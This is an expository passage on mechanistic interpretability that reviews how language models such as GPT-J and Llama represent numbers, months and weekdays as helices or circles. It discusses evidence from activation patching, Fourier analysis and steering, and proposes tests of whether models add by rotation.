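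Resets are central to the theory of automata. A *semiautomaton* consists of a set of states and a rule for how each input symbol changes the state. In the 1960s, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of simple groups and copies of the two-reset monoid can simulate any finite semiautomaton. Simple groups are groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones. In a cascade, each component responds to the input and to the states of the components before it, as the hours on a digital clock change only when the minutes go from 59 to 0. An account of irreversible computation must therefore include the two-reset monoid.

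In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that, under idealised training conditions, a two-layer network learns to multiply a sequence of group elements one irrep at a time. They propose semiautomata as the next step after groups. The learning result cannot carry over to semiautomata unchanged, because a network that had learned only the irreps of the two-reset monoid could not determine which value to write.

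Their results on depth depend less on inverses. A deep network can combine neighbouring elements in pairs, then repeatedly combine the results in pairs, handling a sequence of length *k* in about log *k* layers. This needs only associativity. According to Marchetti and colleagues, Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can simulate every semiautomaton with logarithmic depth, and those with only solvable groups (groups built up from commutative ones) with constant depth but greater width. The switch is a simple case, because only the most recent reset matters and attention can look it up directly. These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

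### Looking for a monoid in language

Whether the features of any natural-language concept have a monoid structure appears to be an open question. All these networks learned artificial tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not examine larger models. They point out that joining token sequences is itself a monoid operation, but this is true of all text, so it doesn't help predict the features of a particular concept.

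Dates would be a good test case, because the operation "replace the date with its month" is idempotent and merges about thirty dates at a time. An analyst could fit one linear map with a constant term from the activations for the dates in eight of the months to the activations for those months' names. If the model represents the operation with such a map, the same map should send the dates in the other four months to the right names. It should also leave the activations for all twelve month names unchanged, although the fit never used them as inputs. To measure how well an arbitrary grouping scores, the analyst could shuffle the dates among the months and fit the map again.

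## Working through numbers, which are periodic and ordered at once

The numbers from 0 to 99 are ordered, like years, but their last digits also repeat every ten steps, as months repeat every twelve. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how language models represent these numbers. One combines a line with several circles, and another gives each decimal digit its own circle. The third, from Karkada and colleagues, describes both number lines and historical years as waves on an interval. The accounts make different claims about symmetry, but much of the published evidence fits more than one.

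### A line and several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three models with six to eight billion parameters. Each reads a number below 100 as one token, so the number has a single activation vector at each layer. In GPT-J's vectors after the first layer, the leading principal component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform over the numbers from 0 to 360 also had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark put the line and the waves into one formula for the activation of a number *a*:

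$$h(a)=C\,\Big(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big)^{\top}$$

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix *C* maps the nine functions into the model's space. With only one period, the points would climb steadily while going round, as on a spiral staircase, which is why the full shape is called a generalised helix. The sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, so only eight of the functions contribute.

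Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods partly by judgement. They chose period 100 because it was strong in the Fourier transform, but also because people count in tens. The peak at period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360, since the transform of an odd number of points has no frequency of exactly one half. Their later experiments did support period 2.

To fit the helix, they reduced each layer's activations to 100 principal components, used linear regression to predict these from the nine functions, and mapped the result back to the full space.

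### Replacing the model's vectors with the fit

To test whether the model uses the helix, which a good fit alone does not show, Kantamneni and Tegmark used *activation patching*. They ran the model on a sum such as *a* + *b* and saved its vector for *a*. Then they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the saved one, and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. They repeated this with the helix's approximation of the saved vector. If the approximation keeps everything the model needs, the score should rise as much as before.

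For GPT-J, the table gives each approximation's largest average rise at any layer, as a percentage of the largest rise from the actual vector. A figure above 100 means the approximation raised the score more than the actual vector did.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 86 | 82 | 74 | 37 |
| *a* − 23 | 95 | 88 | 83 | 39 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 83 | 78 | 96 | 83 |
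| *a* × 1.5 | 66 | 62 | 85 | 62 |
| remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 113 | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 68 | 65 | 71 | 44 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the effect of the actual vector, while the principal components recover 74 per cent. Principal components are a demanding comparison because no other set of the same number of directions retains more variance. The helix retains less variance but more of the information used for addition. Its linear part contributes little, since the circles alone recover 82 per cent.

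The helix does worse than principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The equation is the biggest problem for the helix, because the model only has to repeat the number and the helix still recovers just 68 per cent of the effect. GPT-J's vectors must therefore contain something about the number that the helix leaves out. The formula also stops working at 100, where the leading principal component jumps.

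The controls support the helix. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still did better than principal components when patched in for the other 20 per cent, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's dimensions from the activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

Other models have wave-like number vectors too. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained simple decoders to identify the numbers 0 to 999 from their input embeddings. A decoder built on sines and cosines identified unseen numbers almost perfectly in most models and did better than decoders built on a line, a logarithm or binary digits. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly resemble waves. It still got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong,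 so a model can evidently add well without sinusoidal embeddings.

The four periods also summarise a larger set of frequencies. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in every model they compared. Their decoders also worked on numbers in ordinary prose on subjects such as medicine and cooking, mostly with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

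### Adding one

On the helix, adding *n* to a number turns the circles by 180*n*, 72*n*, 36*n* and 3.6*n* degrees. The line needs a constant as well, because no matrix can turn *a* into *a* + *n* by multiplying *a* alone:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ n&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ a\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\ a+n\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is a *shear*. Multiplying the shear for *m* by the shear for *n* gives the shear for *m* + *n*, and the rotations combine in the same way, so the helix is an exact representation of the integers, with no composition error.

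However, the shear does not preserve lengths, and no change of axes can make it do so. The entry *n* grows without limit, whereas the powers of a length-preserving matrix stay bounded in any coordinates. The theorems about approximate representations don't help here, because these matrices already compose exactly. Representing numbers requires a wider class of exact representations, including ones that don't preserve lengths, rather than an approximate group.

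Like the two resets, the shear cannot split into irreps, because the only line it maps to itself is the one through (0, 1). Its diagonal contains the constant irrep twice, and *n* appears only off the diagonal. A list of irreps would therefore include the helix's circles but miss the number line.

This wider class rules out very little, because the powers of any invertible matrix compose and so give a representation of the integers. The polynomial in the patching table, for example, has degree nine, and replacing *a* by *a* + 1 gives another polynomial of degree nine. With a constant included, "add one" therefore acts on it as an exact matrix. Yet the polynomial recovers only 37 per cent of the effect on addition. The patching results therefore support the particular periods of the helix, which could not have been identified from the algebra alone.

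Even the shear is needed only if the line continues. Between 0 and 99, a circle with a period of 10,000 would bend away from a straight line by less than 1 per cent of the arc's length, and "add one" would rotate it. A hundred numbers are hardly enough to distinguish such a circle from a line. Since GPT-J's line breaks at 100, the safest description is a partial symmetry, like "ten years later" within a limited range.

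### Separate digits

Levy and Geva propose in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) that models represent each decimal digit on its own circle. They started from the mistakes that Llama 3 8B makes. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in one digit, its error rate was 6 per cent for the units digit, 3 per cent for the tens and 8 per cent for the hundreds. If the model compared positions on a line, numbers that differ by hundreds should be much easier to tell apart than numbers that differ by units.

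They then trained a linear map for each digit that sends a number's activation to that digit's place on a circle. On 200 unseen numbers up to 2,000, these maps recovered every digit of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was usually below 20 per cent for digits in other bases, although it was higher for base 5. Mapping the whole number to a single circle recovered it less than 1 per cent of the time.

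To test whether Llama uses the circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to it without a carry. For example, 375 should become 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, far more than the 0.1 per cent expected from random replacement, and a number close to it in about half. Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also use other representations. They also had to magnify the change 19-fold.

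### Carries

Adding digits separately gives the wrong answer whenever there is a carry, so 27 + 15 becomes 32 instead of 42. For a units digit *u*, *u* of the ten digits that can be added to it cause a carry, so carries occur for 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 of the 100 pairs of units digits.

Two-digit numbers form a group under addition without carries, but it differs from the group they form under ordinary addition with 99 followed by 0. Without carries, ten copies of any number add up to 00, while in ordinary addition ten ones make 10.

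The difference appears on the circle for the tens digit, where *F*(*a*) is a rotation by 36 degrees times the tens digit of *a*. *F*(*a*)*F*(*b*) equals *F*(*a* + *b*) unless the addition carries into the tens digit, in which case it falls 36 degrees short. This composition error of 0.618 is too large for the theorem of Grove, Karcher and Ruh to apply.

The averaging procedure for approximate representations works anyway, with a striking result. Write *a* as 10*t* + *u*. When one adds *a* to each of the hundred numbers in turn, the tens digit moves by *t* places in the share 1 − *u*/10 of cases and by *t* + 1 places in the rest. The average angle is

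$$36t\Big(1-\frac{u}{10}\Big)+36(t+1)\frac{u}{10}=36t+3.6u=3.6a$$

degrees. This is the rotation for *a* on the helix's circle of period 100. Averaging the matrices instead of the angles gives the same result to within a quarter of a degree. The helix's slow circle is thus what remains of the tens-digit circle after one repairs its carries.

A digit decoder can therefore hardly distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a model has only the smooth circle of period 100. Turning it back by 16.2 degrees puts every number within 16.2 degrees of the position for its tens digit. Those positions are 36 degrees apart, so rounding to the nearest one always gives the correct digit. Conversely, a pure tens-digit circle accounts for 97 per cent of the variance of the smooth circle. Levy and Geva's decoders recovered whole numbers nine times in ten, so they must have read the tens digit at least that reliably,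 but either account would predict this.

Carries should provide a better test, but the main causal evidence for separate digits comes from sums without carries, where adding each digit separately gives the same answer as ordinary addition. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, identified groups of neurons that respond to the units, tens or hundreds. They ran a model on 347 + 231, whose answer is 578, and replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512, whose answer is 773. If the groups are independent, the model should now answer 573. In Llama 3 8B, such replacements produced the intended answer in 51 per cent of additions for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. Only a supplementary experiment included carries.

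*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied carries directly by having Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. It defines the *carry potential* of a column as the total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. If the first two totals are 14 and 11, the potential is at least 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1. The activations formed a cluster for each output digit, but within and between clusters they varied smoothly with the potential. Errors were most common where the potential was close to a whole number, as if the model estimated it with some noise and then rounded down.

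These results suggest a compromise in which the model outputs separate digits but works out carries from a continuous quantity. For two two-digit numbers, the potential of the tens column is the sum of the units digits divided by 10. Unlike a tens-digit circle, a smooth circle of period 100 carries that information, because each number's position on it depends on its units digit. Mistakes in different columns may also be largely independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined additions with 15 close carries each and found that, for several models, a fixed chance of error at each close carry reproduced the pattern of mistakes.

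### Peaks in every system

All these studies found regular patterns with periods such as 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked how much can be concluded from such a pattern alone. They took the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 and computed their Fourier power at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system trained on ordinary text. These systems included transformers such as Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, models with different architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText.

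Fu and colleagues found the peaks even without a model, when they replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often that number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are common, which would explain the peaks. A list that is high at every multiple of ten and low elsewhere has equal Fourier power at periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. However, such a list has the same value at 3 and 7, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

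Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. They report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for perfect classification. For this comparison they trained several architectures on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. For remainders after division by 10, the transformer reached a kappa of 85 per cent and Gated DeltaNet, a type of recurrent network, reached 78 per cent. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored no better than chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference.

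The choice of optimiser also affected kappa, though it hardly changed the peaks. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered the transformer's kappa from 85 to 72 but raised Mamba-2's from 77 to 80.

### Why a peak is not enough

To see how a large peak can be useless, sort the numbers into *T* classes by their remainder after division by *T*, and let μ*ᵣ* be the average embedding of class *r*. Averaging over a class keeps the waves that repeat every *T* numbers and cancels all the others. The spread of the class averages around their common mean μ is therefore

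$$\frac1T\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of embeddings and Φ*_T* is the total Fourier power at frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T* and so on up to (*T* − 1)/*T*. If Φ*_T* is zero, all the averages coincide. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear classifier can then beat guessing, and in this sense power at period *T* is necessary.

The proof covers only classifiers that depend on differences between the class averages. Suppose four even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a classifier that calls positive values "even" and negative values "odd" is right for six of the eight numbers. Such lopsided classes are probably rare among real embeddings, but the first half of the theorem strictly needs an extra condition to exclude them.

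The second half holds without reservation. Write each number as *n* = *mT* + *r* and give it the one-dimensional embedding

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm$$

The Fourier power at period *T* depends only on *A*, so it can be arbitrarily large. If *B* is greater than (*T* − 1)*A*, the numbers appear on the line in their usual order, and their remainders repeat the cycle 0, 1, …, *T* − 1. A linear classifier with *T* classes cuts the line into at most *T* intervals, each containing nearly equal numbers from every class, so its accuracy is at most 1/*T* + (*T* − 1)/*N*. For the last digits of the numbers below 1,000, this limit is 10.9 per cent.

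The ordinary number line is the case *A* = 1 and *B* = *T*. It has some power at period *T* but no peak there. Other choices of *A* and *B* add a sawtooth, which creates a peak. The helix avoids the problem because its circle of period 10 is in separate dimensions from the line. A classifier can therefore use only the circle, where 3 and 93 coincide even though they are far apart on the line.

What matters is thus the spread between classes compared with the spread within them, in the most favourable direction *v*:

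$$\max_v\frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v}$$

Here *S_B* is the covariance matrix of the class averages and *S_W* is the covariance within classes. Fu and colleagues show that for a given Φ*_T*, the possible values of this ratio can differ by a factor of *T* − 1 times the ratio of *S_W*'s largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The LSTM's within-class spread was very uneven, and its separation ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. This difference is not visible in the Fourier spectrum alone, because the spectrum sums power over all dimensions.

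### Where the usable structure comes from

Fu and colleagues next changed the training text while keeping the transformer and the optimiser fixed. The peaks survived every change, but the kappa for last digits did not:

| Training text | Kappa for last digits (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45.0 |
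| Passages of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Passages of 2 tokens | 40.3 |
| Number sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the original frequencies | chance |

The condition in the last row destroys all co-occurrence between numbers and everything else, so unequal frequency alone can produce the peaks but not the decodable digits, which depend on the nearby words and other numbers. This agrees with the theory of M*, in which word frequency cancels out. Word2vec and a co-occurrence table closely related to M*, both built from the same text, reached kappas of 29 and 27. Such tables contain information about last digits, but a transformer extracts much more from the same text.

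The results also vary with the divisor. The transformer's kappa was 96 for division by 2 and 35 for division by 4, but near chance for 3, 7 and 9. Its kappa of 64 for division by 5 is surprisingly low, because the last digit determines the remainder and the kappa for last digits was 85. In terms of accuracy, that is 71 per cent for remainders and 87 per cent for last digits. The classifier's score depends on how conveniently the embeddings are arranged as well as on what information they contain. On a circle of period 10, the digits 2 and 7 are on opposite sides, so putting them in the same class requires a strong circle of period 5 as well.

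Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the operands had up to nine digits, the models learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly. When every operand and answer was a number below 1,000 represented by a single token, accuracy on the remainders stayed near chance and the Fourier patterns varied with the random seed.

Group theory explains this contrast. The tokeniser splits long numbers into blocks of three digits, and the model must add each pair of blocks, plus any carry, modulo 1,000. Under this addition, the blocks form a cyclic group of order 1,000, whose irreps include periods of 2, 5 and 10. When every answer is a single token, no sum exceeds 999, so the examples would be the same if the numbers wrapped round at 1,111 instead of 1,000. Training on them therefore does not push the embeddings to reflect the cyclic symmetry.

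### Telling the accounts apart

The waves on an interval are the hardest to distinguish from the slow part of the helix. With σ = 1, the value used earlier for the years, a line and a circle of period 100 together reproduce about 99.9 per cent of the variance of each of the two leading centred waves over a hundred numbers. Fitting the numbers from 0 to 99 therefore cannot show whether the period of 100 comes from the decimal system or from the length of the range. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 do not resolve this, although they do show that a smoothly decaying kernel is not a complete explanation.

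Other measurements would distinguish the accounts:

| Measurement | Helix | Separate digits | Waves on an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from 28 to 29 to 30 in the slow dimensions | two equal steps | no movement, then a jump | two small, similar steps |
| Decodable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 | yes | yes, if each digit has several circles | no |
| Faint peaks at periods of about 9.1 and 11.1 | no | yes | no |
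| Slowest wave after halving the range | same period | same period | shorter period |

The faint peaks would come from the jumps of the tens-digit circle. Each should have about 1 per cent of the power at period 100, so an analyst would need clean data to find them.

Researchers have tried some of the items on this list. Kantamneni and Tegmark left the numbers ending in 3 out when they fitted a helix of period 100, then projected those numbers onto it. The omitted numbers landed roughly where a smooth curve would put them, with 93 between 89 and 95. This favours gradual movement over jumps, though fitting a smooth curve may hide small jumps.

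Results for larger numbers complicate all three accounts. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a break at 100 in GPT-J, and Levy and Geva found that in an early layer of Llama 3 8B, numbers up to 99 lie on one half-circle and larger numbers on another. The digit account could accommodate these results if a missing hundreds digit counts as an eleventh value, but it did not predict them.

GPT-J's errors do not clearly show whether it uses a helix or a circle for the tens digit. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent. Missed carries would explain answers that are too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these were no more common when the units digits called for a carry. The helix explains errors of 10 well, because they leave its circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, but a mistake of one place on a tens-digit circle also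 explains them well.

Multiplication gives somewhat better evidence for separate digits. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, examined 3,542 wrong tens digits from Qwen3.5-2B. The wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one in 92.7 per cent of cases, compared with 44.4 per cent expected by chance. The parity of the tens digit has a period of 20 in the whole number, and the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark lacks that period. A code with a separate period-2 component for each digit would explain the result more directly. But similar-sized Llama and Gemma models showed no such effect, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine activations. The result also does not rule out a helix that includes period 20. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that period among those Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition, including sums that involve months.

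Patching within a single decade would test the difference more directly. One could take the model's vector for 31, rotate only its period-100 circle to the position for 38, and ask the model to add 5. Under the digit account, the tens digit is still 3 and the units digit is still 1, so the answer should remain 36. If the model computes carries from the smooth circle, it should sometimes answer 46.

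## Checking whether the model computes with the symmetry its features show

GPT-2 represents weekdays and months in circles, but it cannot do calendar arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues asked it 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, it answered 8 correctly, and it answered 10 of 144 similar questions about months correctly. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. A model can therefore have a circle without using it to calculate. We would expect this from the theory of M*, because word statistics are enough to produce a circle.

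A stronger claim is that a model answers "six months after August" by rotating August's vector 180 degrees. The model itself would then be applying the rotation matrices that represent the twelve shifts. Testing this requires changing the vectors and checking whether the answers change as they would if the model used rotation.

### Moving a day on its circle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did better than GPT-2, answering 31 and 29 of the weekday questions correctly, and 125 and 143 of the month questions. Engels and colleagues intervened on the vector for the starting day or month. At each layer, they reduced the vectors to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the day's ideal position on a circle. To turn a question about Monday into one about Thursday, they set the vector's position in the plane of the circle to Thursday's ideal position and replaced the rest of the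 vector with its average over all the questions, so the angle was the only information about Thursday in the new vector.

The experiment compared changing only the circle with three other interventions: replacing the whole vector with one from a real Thursday question, replacing only the five principal components, and replacing the whole vector with the average. In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole vector. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day scored on average 2.58 higher than the original answer, or odds of about 13 to 1. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the final token of the question.

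Intervening on the circle usually worked better than replacing the five principal components, even though they contain the circle. The comparison is uneven, though, because replacing the components left the rest of the vector unchanged, including any other traces of the original day. In a second, more convincing experiment, Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention in the plane that their sparse autoencoder had found independently of these questions, and the new answer still came out 2.01 ahead. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle.

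So a day's angle is enough to tell the model which day the question is about. What the model then does with the day is a separate matter. Write *f*(*x*, *k*) for the month that comes *k* months after *x*. Correct answers satisfy

$$f(x+j,\,k)=f(x,\,k)+j$$

whatever method produces them. A model that looked up each answer in a table of 144 entries would pass the same test, because replacing August with October would move its answer forward by two months.

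An earlier version of the paper by Engels and colleagues suggested that the models might use trigonometry. In layer 25 of Mistral, the vectors at the final token formed a clear circle of *answers* once the effects of the starting day and the number of days were subtracted. However, the team found no small group of neurons that did the trigonometry, and the published version omits the suggestion.

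### August as the number eight

Feucht and colleagues looked for the calculation itself in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model about months, weekdays and hours, with steps of up to two full cycles, and gave it plain sums such as 6 + 8.

The first clue was that the model always answered correctly when the count stayed within the year, but only 55 per cent of the time when it passed December. A rotation would treat December like any other month. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because questions that pass December also tend to have larger steps. But even with steps of at most twelve months, the reported accuracies imply that the model correctly answered all 66 questions that stayed within the year and only about two thirds of the 78 that did not.

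To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues trained small subspaces whose contents they could swap between questions. If a subspace holds the starting month, moving its contents from "six months after October" to "two months after April" should change the second answer to December. At the final token, just before the neurons of layer 18 act, swapping the starting month worked for 93 per cent of test pairs and swapping the number of months worked for 97 per cent. Just after they act, the starting month was no longer cleanly separable, but swapping the answer worked 85 per cent of the time. Separately trained subspaces for weekdays, hours and plain sums pointed to the same layer.

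The next experiment moved information between tasks. If the model treats a question about months as a sum, putting the result of 6 + 8 into that question should produce February, the second month. At layer 18, transfers from sums produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in each of the three calendar tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers correctly. In the other direction, transferring information from "six months after August" made a plain sum come out as 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both forms, the prediction held in more than 60 per cent of cases, and the transfer never made the name of a month more likely.

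These transfers are hard to reconcile with a rotation. On a twelve-month cycle, totals of 3 and 15 both mean March and both correspond to a turn of 90 degrees, yet questions with these totals produced different numbers when transferred into a sum. When the model wrongly answered questions such as "twenty months after October", the transfer still gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. In these failures, the model often seems to add correctly but not convert the total into the right month.

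### Circles of 2, 5 and 10

The calculation does involve circles, but they have the periods of decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear maps on plain addition problems to read the sines and cosines of the total, and found strong signals at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these maps to change the total in the calendar questions. For example, to change the answer to a month question to June, they set each circle to its position for 6. This worked well on average, but they had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and it largely failed for some questions, such as "three months after January".

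They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, that write to the subspace holding the answer. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Neurons with period 10 respond the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, for steps of up to one cycle in the calendar tasks.

| Task | Normal | The 28 switched off | All others in layer 18 switched off | Guessing |
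|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 4 |
| Sums | 95 | 24 | 86 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. Without them, the model still does much better than guessing, so it must have other ways to reach some answers.

The weekday results are less consistent. Transfers between weekdays and sums fitted only if Monday counted as 5, but changing the circles worked best with Monday as 2 (counting from Saturday as 0). Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The same neurons clearly matter for weekdays, but the evidence for a particular sum is weaker than for months.

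Group theory still describes this calculation, because circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 are irreducible representations of the cyclic group of order ten. But someone who had seen only the ring of months would have predicted the cyclic group of order twelve.

### Whether the two results conflict

The two sets of measurements are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the starting month at its own token, before the model had copied it to the end of the question, while Feucht and colleagues studied the final token at the point where the model adds. A model that read August from its circle, converted it to 8, added 6 and converted 14 to February would pass both sets of tests. But at least for Llama-3.1-8B, the results of Feucht and colleagues conflict with the view of Engels and colleagues that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks.

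The circle in that model could still have two uses. It is present throughout the layers at the month's own token, where it can identify the starting month. A circle of answers also appears at the final token around layers 22 to 25, after the addition, and could help the model choose the right word. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how the model converts the total into a month.

Their failure to find a circle of answers at layer 18 is weak evidence by itself, because they searched only the five leading principal components. Engels and colleagues did find a circle in Mistral, but they also couldn't see it in the leading components until they subtracted other effects. The transfers between tasks are much stronger evidence.

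The first conversion, from August to 8, cannot be a simple linear reading of the main circle. Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the total is odd or even, and switching off just those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours. To work out whether a total is odd, the model needs to know whether the starting month's number is odd. Among the months, odd and even alternate, which is the pattern of wavenumber 6, and

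$$\sum_{m=0}^{11}(-1)^m\cos(30m^\circ-\varphi)=0$$

for every φ. No linear reading of the main circle therefore correlates with this pattern at all. The model must get it from other directions in the month's vector or compute it in the layers between.

Combining the two experiments could test this. In Llama-3.1-8B, one would write October's ideal angle into the vector for August, replace the rest of the vector with its average, and record how the 28 neurons respond. If the neurons respond as they normally do to 10, the circle supplies the number to the adding step.

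The choice of models and prompts may also matter. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of the 144 month questions that Engels and colleagues asked, including at least 77 of the 78 that go past December. Their study scored only the names of months and worded the questions differently. Nobody appears to have repeated the transfers between tasks in Mistral, so Mistral could still be using rotation.

### Features that carry a value

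Some circles form because the model calculates with them. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat", in a form that a linear classifier can detect. These features don't have to be arranged in any particular way, so any pattern among them comes from words that occur together and from limited space. A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear map can read, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle. A network that calculates with two such numbers will show a map or a circle even if its inputs don't tend to occur together.

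To demonstrate this, Prieto and colleagues trained one small network on modular addition and another to give the compass direction between pairs of the thousand largest US cities, such as north-west from Denver to Seattle. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so co-occurrence could not have produced any structure. The addition network formed circles, and the city network formed a map. A linear function fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

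They then removed either the value-coding directions or all the others, which made up over 90 per cent of the dimensions. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Whole embedding | Value-coding directions only | Value-coding directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100 | 94.0 | 3.1 |
| City directions | 97.9 | 93.2 | 22.4 |

With four possible compass points, 22.4 per cent is no better than guessing. Together, the two removals show that these directions are necessary and nearly sufficient for the task. Engels and colleagues tested only whether the circle was sufficient, because they averaged out everything else.

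The two kinds are harder to tell apart for the months. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement follows real co-occurrence. For the months it does, but a model could learn a circle from co-occurrence and later use it to calculate. The definition of a value doesn't help either, because a linear map can read *any* twelve numbers from twelve linearly independent vectors. With cities, one can test the map on places left out of the fit, but with only twelve months, few can be left out. Removing the circle tests more directly whether the model needs it.

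### Steering along the curve

Another kind of experiment moves an activation gradually from one day to another. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, drew a smooth closed curve through the averages, and moved activations along it in 50 steps. They compared the results with those from moving activations in a straight line.

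Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along straight lines, probability tended to jump between days that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the model's output probabilities differed from those it normally produces. The total difference for weekdays was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line, and for months it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also searched, without using the curve, for activations that would make the outputs change in the normal way. For weekdays, the resulting paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

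However, they intervened at layer 28, on the final token, ten layers after the addition that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model. The experiment therefore shows how the model turns an answer into words, but doesn't show how it adds. Wurgaft and colleagues list controlling intermediate quantities as future work. They also built the curve to pass through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, which the straight line misses. A path made of straight segments between neighbouring days would be a fairer comparison, because it would pass through the same averages without following the curve.

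Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, on the weekday's own token. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, so the smooth transitions depend on intervening late. These abrupt changes are compatible with the symmetry of the seven days, but they are evidence against treating an angle that falls between two days as a time or a degree of uncertainty. With prompts such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vectors moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it.

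The same team also ran a good control. They asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's vector up to halfway to the next day. The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of equal size in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours, while an equal push along the off-circle direction that separates "early" from "late" changed it by one to two hours. An intervention of this size can therefore affect the predicted time, but moving the vector along the circle barely does.

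### A test for rotation

The following procedure tests whether a model adds months by rotation. A negative result would not count against the explanation of the circle's origin, because that explanation is based on word counts.

1. Ask all 144 questions and compare different starting months for the same number of steps. A rotation should be equally accurate for all of them. If accuracy drops consistently when the count passes December, that is evidence against rotation. Equal accuracy proves little, because a good lookup table would also achieve it.

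2. Find the layer and token where the starting month and the number of steps become an answer, by swapping subspaces between questions that were not used to fit them. Use random subspaces of the same size as a control. Later interventions should target this point, because changing the month before the addition or the answer after it cannot show how the model adds.

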